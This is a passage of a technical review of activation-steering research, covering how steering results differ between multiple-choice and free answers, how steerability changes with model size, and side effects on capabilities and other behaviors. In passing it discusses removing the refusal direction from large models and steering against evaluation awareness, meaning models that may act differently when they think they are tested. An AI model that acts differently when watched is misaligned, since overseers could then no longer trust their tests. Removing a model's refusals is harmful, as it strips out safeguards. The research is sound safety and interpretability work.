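Panickssery and colleagues had already found that a refusal vector could change multiple-choice probabilities without changing free-form answers. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example of the same problem with corrigibility. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting changes and asked it to authorize a more formal tone. The model chose to authorize the change when the question listed two options, but in a free-form answer it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

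Free text can also hide an effect of steering. With a vector for impatience, the model completed a sentence by choosing to wait a year for a better car. At the deciding word, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words without steering. With the vector, "immediate" and "latter" (meaning the later car) each had a probability of 0.39, so another random sample might have given the impatient answer.

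The mismatch partly depends on how experimenters make the vector. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made vectors from full answers for five of the behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues had tested. They used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and excluded settings that made more than a few answers disfluent. Averaging activations over the whole answer produced large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination score rose from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors from only the last token of each answer raised it from 0.25 to 0.39 at best.

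The discriminability index (d′) remained useful for choosing a layer. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best possible gain in multiple choice, and 100% in free answers when vectors were averaged over the whole response.

Judging individual answers from their activations was much harder. Hundia and colleagues tested whether they could tell from an answer's position along the steering direction if it showed the behavior. In multiple choice, this worked almost perfectly for impatience, corrigibility and hallucination, but hardly better than chance for sycophancy and survival instinct. In free answers, the results varied widely between behaviors and models. Training activations can therefore help developers choose where to steer, but developers still have to check the text to find failures.

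Some conclusions carry over between multiple choice and free answers. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the mean difference was the best steering method for most datasets in both formats. This helps in choosing a method but doesn't show that a given behavior will respond equally well in both. The finding that a third of multiple-choice questions move the wrong way also doesn't mean that steering would backfire in a third of conversations.

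### The sizes of the models

Most conclusions about steerability rest on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Work | Parameters | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 7 and 14 billion, with some checks at 2 and 70 billion | Multiple choice |
| Braun | 7 billion | Multiple choice |
| *Signatures of Steerability* | Six models, 3 to 14 billion | Multiple choice |
| Bas and Novak | 8 billion | Free answers |
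| Pres and colleagues | 7 billion | Mainly free answers |
| Hundia and colleagues | Three models, 8 to 9 billion | Both |

Behaviors that are easy to steer in a small model tend to be easy to steer in a larger one. Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Scores for Gemma 2 2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also correlated strongly with those for the other models, which suggests that the pattern extends to those sizes. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Every model answered the same questions, so the correlations could reflect either the concepts themselves or the way the questions are written.

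The correlations do not show whether larger models are easier or harder to steer overall. If every behavior became half as steerable at 70 billion parameters, their order, and therefore the rank correlation, would stay the same.

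## Experiments that compare models of different sizes

To learn whether steering gets easier or harder as models grow, researchers have to apply the same method to models of several sizes and compare how large the effects are, not just how they rank. Some of these experiments have reported weaker effects in larger models, some stronger effects, and some about the same. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters steered and how they measured the effects.

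### Refusal in Llama 2 Chat

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* tested CAA on the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The contrast pairs came from multiple-choice questions. In one, a user asks for help stealing money, answer A declines and answer B offers tips. The experimenters added or subtracted the resulting vector at one layer at a time and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. They took the largest change at any layer as the peak effect, and fitted a curve to the three results:

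y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

In this formula, x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. It gives a peak effect of about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion model and 0.08 for the 70-billion model. More than 90% of the fall therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The effect hardly changes between 13 and 70 billion, although the number of parameters grows more than fivefold.

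The formula has three adjustable parameters and the experiment covered only three model sizes, so a close fit is little evidence of the trend's true shape. The formula also fails outside the tested range. For a model the size of GPT-2-XL, it predicts a peak effect of 1.36, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

The steering may also have been stronger in the 7-billion-parameter model. The experimenters scaled each steering vector to the average length of the individual differences that were averaged to make it. This corrects for the shortening that occurs when differences in varied directions partly cancel, but it does not account for the length of the residual stream, so the steering strength relative to that length may have differed between models.

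At every size, steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it. The experimenters suggest that safety training had already moved the models most of the way toward refusal, so steering could move them further in the other direction. If the larger models were already closer to always refusing, the same amount of steering toward refusal would have a smaller effect on them.

The result also covers only one behavior, tested with multiple-choice questions, a format in which Panickssery and colleagues had found changes that did not carry over to free answers. Arditi and colleagues largely removed refusal from the free answers of models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a small multiple-choice effect at 70 billion does not mean that steering cannot change refusal at that size.

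### One-word concepts in Pythia

Pythia is a family of base models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing its sizes isolates the effect of parameter count better than comparing sizes of Llama or Qwen does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The targets were pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "even" and "odd". For each pair, the experimenter averaged the activations for prompts with the first answer and subtracted the average for prompts with the second. Adding this difference to the activations for prompts with the second answer should make the first answer more probable. The effect size is the increase in that probability.

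The work also proposes using a concept's linear accessibility to predict whether it will respond to steering. Linear accessibility at a given layer is the fraction of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first. The logit lens takes the model's final conversion into word probabilities and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer.

The reasoning behind the predictor is that the conversion is roughly linear:

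output(x + v) ≈ output(x) + output(v)

Adding a steering vector v should raise the probability of a word if the model's output step, applied to v alone, favors that word. High accessibility indicates that the model already represents the concept in a form the output step can use.

Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a concept's peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with almost no accessibility also had almost no effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. For example, the pair "even" and "odd" had an accessibility of 0.27 in Gemma 2 2B, but steering barely moved the answer because the vector did not point toward the word "odd".

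The results for the Pythia family cover 23 pairs:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The mean effect was about 3.4 times as large in the largest of the five models as in the smallest. The whole increase came between 160 and 410 million parameters, and the 410-million-parameter model had the largest mean effect.

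The number of accessible concepts grew more steadily, from 5 to 9, and stopped growing at 2.8 billion parameters. The paper calls these concepts steerable, although the count is based on accessibility, not on a measured effect. Accessibility depends heavily on whether the model knows the answer. In several question sets for Gemma 2 2B, accessibility ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and was at most 0.17 on the others. Larger Pythia models may have more accessible concepts mainly because they answer more of the questions correctly. In that limited sense, the range of steerable concepts grows with size, since a vector can't bring out an answer the model hasn't learned.

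The experimenter added the unscaled differences, so this comparison doesn't match relative strength either.

### Matched strength in Qwen3

Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstractions. They matched steering strength across models by making the added vector a set fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. To test the concept "Paris", they added its direction while the model processed neutral prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of words about Paris rose relative to words about Tokyo. Paris passed only if the Tokyo direction reversed the effect and random directions did not produce it.

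They also chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using some of the concepts to make the choice and the rest to compute the score. In an earlier run with fewer concepts, they had steered every model two thirds of the way through its layers, at a relative strength of 1. The share of concepts that passed, from the smallest model to the largest, was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which looks like a sharp decline with size. When they chose the layer and strength for each model, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Every model responded best about 80% of the way through its layers, so the fixed layer had been too early for all of them.

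The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that interval allows anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. For comparison, the effect in Qwen3 32B was 4.9. The experiment found no clear trend, but it is better evidence against a large decline than against a large increase.

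Steering also worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, with effects ranging from 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B to 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. Wu and colleagues conclude that concepts remain steerable at these sizes, but they draw no trend from the figures because they searched fewer settings and the models come from different families. On the Llama 2 result, they point out that a procedure that doesn't match steering strengths can create an apparent decline as easily as an apparent rise.

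### Overriding a fact in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, reports the most pessimistic result. It argues that steering works only within a limited range of strengths. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers and answers as usual, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. Steering by adding a single vector would stop working if that range disappeared as models improved.

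The experimenter had Claude test this on Google's Gemma 3 models by trying to make them answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon). The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence saying what a caracara is. Claude applied it at a range of strengths and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". Claude also gave the steered models five simple Python problems to see when their abilities began to fail.

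The usable window is the range of steering strengths at which a model answers "owl" but can still solve the coding problems. If the model fails the coding problems before it starts to answer "owl", there is no window. In the Gemma 3 test, the window narrowed as the models grew, and the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same pattern appeared in the three smallest models on two more questions, about geography and planets.

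This test covers a range of strengths in each model and compares the intended effect with the damage, so it does not depend on matching relative strength, as a comparison at one fixed coefficient does. However, with only five coding problems, a single failure changes the score by 20 percentage points. The caracara vector was also an odd choice, because "hawk" is wrong too. The vector pushed the model from one wrong answer toward another, not directly away from "falcon". The two later questions fixed this by contrasting a wrong answer with the right one, but only in the smaller models.

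The post and the discussion below it offer several reasons not to generalize:

- A specific false fact may be an unusually hard target. The experimenter considers this the most likely reason that steering worked so badly overall, while remaining worried that it worked worse in larger models.
- The vector was crude. One commenter recommended steering at more layers and testing more varied questions. Another argued that larger models may represent concepts in more complex shapes, so that adding a straight vector pushes the activations into states the model never normally reaches.
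- More elaborate methods may hold up better. A commenter who had trained a different kind of intervention, which acts through the model's weights, saw no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The experimenter accepted that better methods might work, but replied that having to keep inventing them would be a poor basis for safety. The test was meant to resemble steering against evaluation awareness, where developers want a model to believe falsely that it is not being tested. The experimenter acknowledges in the post that the comparison is loose. A model learns during training that a caracara is a falcon, but it has to guess from the conversation whether it is being tested, and a guess may be easier to change.

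Differences in factual recall could also explain part of the trend. If a small model doesn't assign a high probability to any one answer about what a caracara is, the vector can change its answer more easily. The test would then measure each model's factual recall as much as its steerability.

### Summaries and other long text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) found the opposite trend when they steered models writing summaries. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers while the experimenters steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. Each vector for sentiment, readability or toxicity came from 100 contrast pairs, and the coefficients ranged from −5 to 5.

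Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability in models of every size tested. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.08 without steering, −0.55 at a steering coefficient of −2 and 0.79 at +2. Larger models responded more strongly, and their text stayed coherent and faithful to the source at coefficients that badly damaged the writing of smaller models.

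The examples illustrate the difference, although they involve different articles and coefficients. The 1-billion-parameter Llama, steered with a coefficient of 1.5, contradicted itself about whether the airline Finnair had flown over Ukraine. Qwen3 32B, steered with a coefficient of 1, gave a conversation about homework and a bad workplace a hopeful tone but kept the homework details right.

Braun and colleagues used unscaled vectors, so the relative strength of steering probably varied from model to model. At moderate coefficients, however, this can't easily explain the whole result, because a change in strength would have raised or lowered control and damage together. The larger models had more control and less damage, which suggests that their range of usable strengths really was wider. However, the experimenters chose layers by a rule of thumb that may have suited some sizes better than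 others.

Toxicity was the exception, because steering seldom produced toxic summaries until the coefficient was above about 2, and by then the text was often just repeated swear words. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training, since it appeared in all the models.

Resistance of that kind may also matter in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026), which compares two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To get examples of bad behavior for training safety classifiers, the researchers steered both models toward toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a source text. They made vectors in four ways and scored responses of up to 256 tokens for the target behavior, coherence and variety.

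The smaller model generally gave better results. Deshpande and colleagues call this surprising and note that earlier evidence on model size was contradictory. Part of the gap could come from the setup. In their main experiments, they added a vector at every layer, so the 32-billion-parameter model, which has more layers, received more additions. They also did not adjust the coefficient for the norm of the residual stream. With only two models, any other difference between them could look like an effect of size.

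### Tasks learned from examples

In the broadest comparison, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering methods developed on a few models work on others. They tried three methods, none of them CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A model given "hot, cold" and "big, small" can often continue the pattern and give the opposite of a new word. To make a function vector for such a task, the experimenters run the model on prompts that contain examples, average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task, and sum these averages. They then add the result to the residual stream when the prompt has no examples. For a task vector, which is simpler, they record the residual stream at one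 layer after five examples, then put it in place of the stream at that layer when the model processes a new word without examples.

The third method, DoLa, compares the final layer's word probabilities with those of an earlier layer and favors words whose probability has risen, without changing activations. It is meant to make answers more factual. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

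The experimenters tested the vector methods on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words. The table shows the share of all combinations of model and task in which the steered model reached a given fraction of the accuracy it had with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
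| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Searching over the number of attention heads and a strength multiplier from 0.5 to 64 more than doubled the share of combinations in which function vectors recovered 90% of the accuracy. Function vectors can be short compared with the residual stream, so some models responded only to a scaled-up vector. At the default strength, many of these models would have appeared unsteerable.

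Model size did not predict how well function vectors worked, but task vectors were more consistent in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. Da Silva and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they compared models by number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, width and other architectural features. Further training after pretraining helped function vectors on average and hurt task vectors. Two methods with the same purpose can therefore rank the same models differently, so it is hard to describe a model's steerability without naming the method.

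### Why the results conflict

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites one earlier finding that steering effectiveness varies non-linearly with model size and another that larger models are not necessarily more steerable. The newer comparisons differ in at least three ways that could affect the trend with size.

| Work | Models (parameters) | Target | Strength | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
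| *Scaling laws* | Llama 2 Chat, 7–70B | Refusal in multiple choice | Scaled to the contrast pairs | Effect falls, then levels off |
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Pythia, 0.16–6.9B | One-word answers | Unscaled | More accessible concepts, uneven effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6–14B | Words linked to a concept | Matched to the residual stream | No clear trend |
| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3, several sizes | A false answer | Range of strengths | Usable window closes |
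| Braun and colleagues | Three families, 0.6–70B | Topic, sentiment, readability | Unscaled, range of coefficients | More control, less damage |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Four unwanted behaviors | Range of coefficients | Mostly worse |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 models, 1.5B to about 70B | Tasks learned from examples | Range for function vectors | Depends on the method |

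Larger Gemma 3 models were easier to steer toward a style or topic in a summary, but harder to steer toward a false fact. Both results come from the same generation of models, so generation can't explain all of the disagreement about the effect of size. The target, the vector or the scoring method must have caused the difference.

The choice of score can change how steerability appears to vary with model size. Suppose a steering vector raises the log-odds of an answer by 1 in two models. The answer's probability rises by 0.23 if it started at 0.50 in the first model, but by only 0.06 if it started at 0.90 in the second. Reporting probabilities would therefore make the second model look much less steerable, even though the change in log-odds was the same. Larger models are often more certain of their answers, so this could account for some of the decline in Llama 2. Wu and colleagues avoided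 the problem by using log-probabilities.

A steering vector can also have a real effect that doesn't come from its intended concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the correct function vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, while three vectors built in a similar way scored 0.61 to 0.67. Without such a control, an experimenter could mistake a model's general sensitivity to large changes in its activations for steerability. Of the comparisons across sizes, only the one by Wu and colleagues clearly ruled out this explanation for each concept.

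The effect of model size on steering seems to depend most on the type of target. Steering worked as well or better in larger models when the vector changed something the model had no strong tendency to preserve, such as the mood of a summary or the subject of a neutral sentence. It worked less well in larger models when it went against a known fact or a trained behavior. This pattern comes from only a handful of experiments and has exceptions. When Braun and colleagues combined toxicity steering with a prompt that asked for toxic language, larger Llama models responded more. Removing the refusal direction also goes against training, yet it works in large models.

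### Testing the proposed explanations

*Scaling laws* suggests that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation poorly. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves roughly 19 layers after the intervention in the 7-billion-parameter model, 24 in the 13-billion version and 48 in the 70-billion version. The effect fell by more than half between the 7-billion and 13-billion models, a difference of only about 5 remaining layers, but hardly fell between the 13-billion and 70-billion models, a difference of about 24.

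Braun and colleagues also point to the extra layers in large models, but to explain the opposite result, that steering gets stronger with size. They think the extra layers absorb the disturbance, so the text stays coherent while control increases. Both accounts could be true for different steering targets, but neither explains why later layers would remove a push toward refusal and preserve one toward cheerfulness. The number of layers alone is therefore not enough to predict how steering will change with size.

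There is better evidence that later layers could undo steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* added a vector at its usual layer in two models, then subtracted it at progressively later layers. It found no sign that the vector's early effect quickly became self-sustaining. The effect seems to depend on the vector staying in the residual stream for some number of layers, so later layers could counteract it. One commenter on the Gemma 3 test attributed resistance to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance in earlier parts. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returns to its task under steering, but none of the size comparisons measured whether such recovery caused the smaller effects.

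The Gemma 3 experimenter favors redundant recall as the explanation. Larger models may retrieve a fact through several mechanisms spread over many layers, so a vector added at one point overrides only some of them. This fits the contrast between the two Gemma 3 results, because a summary's mood does not depend on retrieving a stored answer. It also fits Wu and colleagues' experiments, which made "Paris" more probable in neutral prompts where no other answer was correct.

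Steering can make small models give false answers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a vector made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". This worked at layer 22 of 26, but the same method had no effect at layer 13. When steering fails to change a model's answer about a fact, the reason may therefore be a badly chosen layer. To test the redundancy explanation properly, an experimenter would have to search for the best layer in each model, steer at several layers at once, and compare facts that all the models know equally well.

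Some researchers expect the opposite trend because larger models might represent concepts more cleanly. The most direct support comes from the Pythia models, where mean accessibility roughly doubled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. But nearly all of that increase came before 2.8 billion, and the mean steering effect did not follow it closely. *Scaling laws* also suggests that larger models might separate their features more precisely, because the best layers for adding and subtracting the refusal vector were two apart in the smallest Llama 2 model, one apart in the next and identical in the largest. With only one behavior and three models, a difference of one or two layers could easily be chance.

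Cleaner representations should make it easier to find a vector that changes only the intended concept, but they would not guarantee larger effects either, because the model may still have other evidence that outweighs the vector. For example, a large model can represent "owl" and "falcon" very distinctly and, for the same reason, be hard to steer into classifying a caracara as an owl.

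## Side effects on capabilities and other behavior

A dose-response curve shows how a steering vector's intended effect and the damage it causes change with steering strength. Weak steering changes almost nothing, and the text becomes incoherent if steering is too strong. The usable window is the range of strengths in between, which closed in the larger Gemma 3 models.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with an SAE feature for awareness of gender bias and asked it to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" (*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*). Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment on women's historical predominance in nursing. At a factor of 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about the lack of men in elementary teaching.

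Damage often starts small and then grows quickly as steering strength increases, possibly because most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and has a relative strength of r, rescaling multiplies the original activation by 1/√(1 + r²). The original activation keeps 96% of its size at a relative strength of 0.3, 71% at 1, and 32% at 3.

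### Steering on a capability budget

Raj measured how far CAA can push a model before the damage exceeds a fixed limit. The experiment covered four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and the seven behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues had steered. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gives 56 combinations. For each one, Raj followed the same procedure:

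1. Build the vector from one part of the data, and use a second part to find the layer where steering has the largest effect.
2. At that layer, try coefficients from −2 to 2 and measure accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).
3. Set a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, the most accuracy the model may lose on any of the three. A coefficient qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change stays within the budget. Choose the qualifying coefficient with the largest effect on the behavior, or zero if no other coefficient is both useful and affordable.
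4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test them on new questions about the behavior and new benchmark questions. The setting survives if steering still works and the loss is still within budget. A setting that fails gets no replacement.

| Budget | Combinations steered | Survived | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
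| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioral effects were nearly the same on new questions. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 when Raj chose the settings. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered combinations kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within budget on the new benchmark questions.

Part of that failure rate comes from the strictness of the test. Suppose steering changes 3% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the confidence interval is still more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at the 1-point budget may reflect statistical uncertainty as well as real damage. This uncertainty affects the 3-point and 5-point results less, and about a quarter of the settings failed at those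 budgets too.

The models differed despite being about the same size. At the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 settings survived in Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 in Mistral. At the 1-point budget, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 steered settings surviving, while none of Llama 2's 3 did.

Raj also tested whether the vectors worked merely by disturbing the model. For each frozen setting, Raj compared the real vector with random vectors scaled to change the model's next-word predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The random vectors had almost no average effect on the target behavior. In principle, then, the intended effect can be separated from the disturbance, and a better vector might achieve the same change with less damage.

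### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Setting the budget with three benchmarks did not prevent losses on other tests. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, because Raj used 64 problems and each one is worth 1.6 points.

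The difference between GSM8K and the protected benchmarks probably comes from answer length. To answer an MMLU question, the model only has to produce one letter, so steering has one chance to cause a mistake. A math solution has many steps, and an early mistake can make all the later ones wrong. If steering added a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, about 10% of otherwise correct solutions would fail. Steering could do even more harm to models that write long reasoning before they answer, though Raj did not test any.

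Steering at this budget also affected free-form answers unevenly. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behavior.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction both when its vector was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the hallucination vector raised hallucination as much as adding it did, although it should have made the models more accurate. Llama 3.1's answers had not ended by the 4,096-token limit on seven prompts when Raj steered the model away from refusal and on five when Raj steered it toward hallucination. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this failure, because the model never has to finish a text.

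### When one behavior changes others

Steering can also change behaviors that capability benchmarks don't cover. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured these changes in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B for 67 behaviors, including showing initiative, giving examples and detecting harmful intent.

For each behavior, the researchers found the widest range of coefficients that left the text fluent, then steered at five strengths within that range on 96 prompts, which included coding tasks, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests. A judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each model's results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the slope of the measured behavior's score against the steering coefficient. Multiplying this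 slope by the width of the usable range gives the total change in score.

Steering one behavior also significantly changed about 22 others in Gemma 3 4B, 32 in Gemma 3 12B and 33 in Qwen2.5 7B. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

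Most of these changes followed a few patterns. The largest accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix and mainly separates elaborate answers from terse ones. A vector for initiative, for instance, also tends to produce longer explanations and more examples. Answer length by itself explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the models weren't simply writing more.

Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs, as in this example.

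That asymmetry undermines a common safety check, in which researchers compare two steering vectors by cosine similarity and assume that dissimilar vectors won't interfere. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that steering toward behavior A increases behavior B while steering toward B decreases A. Ong and colleagues found that the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal vector could still change refusal. Raj also found a weak relation, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between similarity and the signed effect of one behavior's vector on another behavior, but almost no correlation between similarity and the size of that effect.

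### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that needs no steered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and used them to train two things. The first is a probe for each behavior, a linear formula that estimates the behavior's score from activations at a later layer. The second is a linear map W that predicts activations at that later layer from activations at the steering layer. The forecast effect of steering behavior A on behavior B is then

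effect of A on B ≈ (W v_A) · r_B

where v_A is the steering vector for A and r_B is the probe for B. The map carries the push forward through the network, and the probe reads off how much of B it contains. For the reverse effect, the formula uses B's steering vector and A's probe, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs.

Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 of the 67 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably.

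The method was worse at predicting which side effects would be large. A simple average of how much each behavior had changed under other vectors did better, because some behaviors are sensitive to almost any steering. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but the forecasts can't replace the tests because at least a fifth of the predicted directions were wrong.

The measurements also depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors, those ratings correlated with the judge's above 0.7 for only four. The finding that side effects are common is more reliable than any single entry in the matrices.

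### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of side effects in a large commercial model. The researchers chose 29 of the features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias or politics. They added each feature's direction at nine steering strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the model on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

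MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, and the PubMedQA results were similar. The range, which the researchers called a "sweet spot", was the same for all 29 features. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depended more on the strength of steering than on the concept being steered.

Steering between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers substantially. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion across that range increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Some of the largest effects were on topics other than the feature's own. The same feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. The feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes.

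Researchers had named the feature after the texts in which it was active, so its name was a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. Steering with a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias could make a model avoid bias, or it could only make gender more prominent in its answers. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict the effects of steering with it.

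Steering with features for neutrality or multiple perspectives had more useful side effects, reducing bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the feature for multiple perspectives lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the test. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

The spillover between political topics may come from associations in the model rather than from steering itself. Durmus and colleagues gave Claude written instructions to adopt various views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights, and 51% when told to generally oppose abortion. A model trained on human text has presumably learned that these opinions often go together, so any method that changes one may change the other.

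The evaluation may have missed some damage because every test was multiple choice. Raj later found that a model could keep its accuracy in that format while getting worse at math. The researchers also steered the model while it read the question, so some of the damage they measured may have come from misreading. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported similar problems in a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Steering a refusal feature made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

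### One vector, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that produces four different behaviors at four different coefficients. For example, the vector might make the model write with negative sentiment at one coefficient and produce an unrelated behavior at another. This is a counterexample to the assumption, made in most work on side effects, that increasing a vector's coefficient produces more of the same behavior.

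In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding both at once steers it toward a third task, unrelated to either. If directions always stood for concepts that combine by addition, the sum should have produced a mixture of the first two tasks.

These results are possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and respond to the whole altered activation, so training can search for a vector that produces a suitable activation at each chosen strength. A steering vector contains thousands of numbers, which gives training many ways to satisfy several goals at once. Subramani and colleagues had already used this flexibility to make a model reproduce an entire sentence with a single vector.

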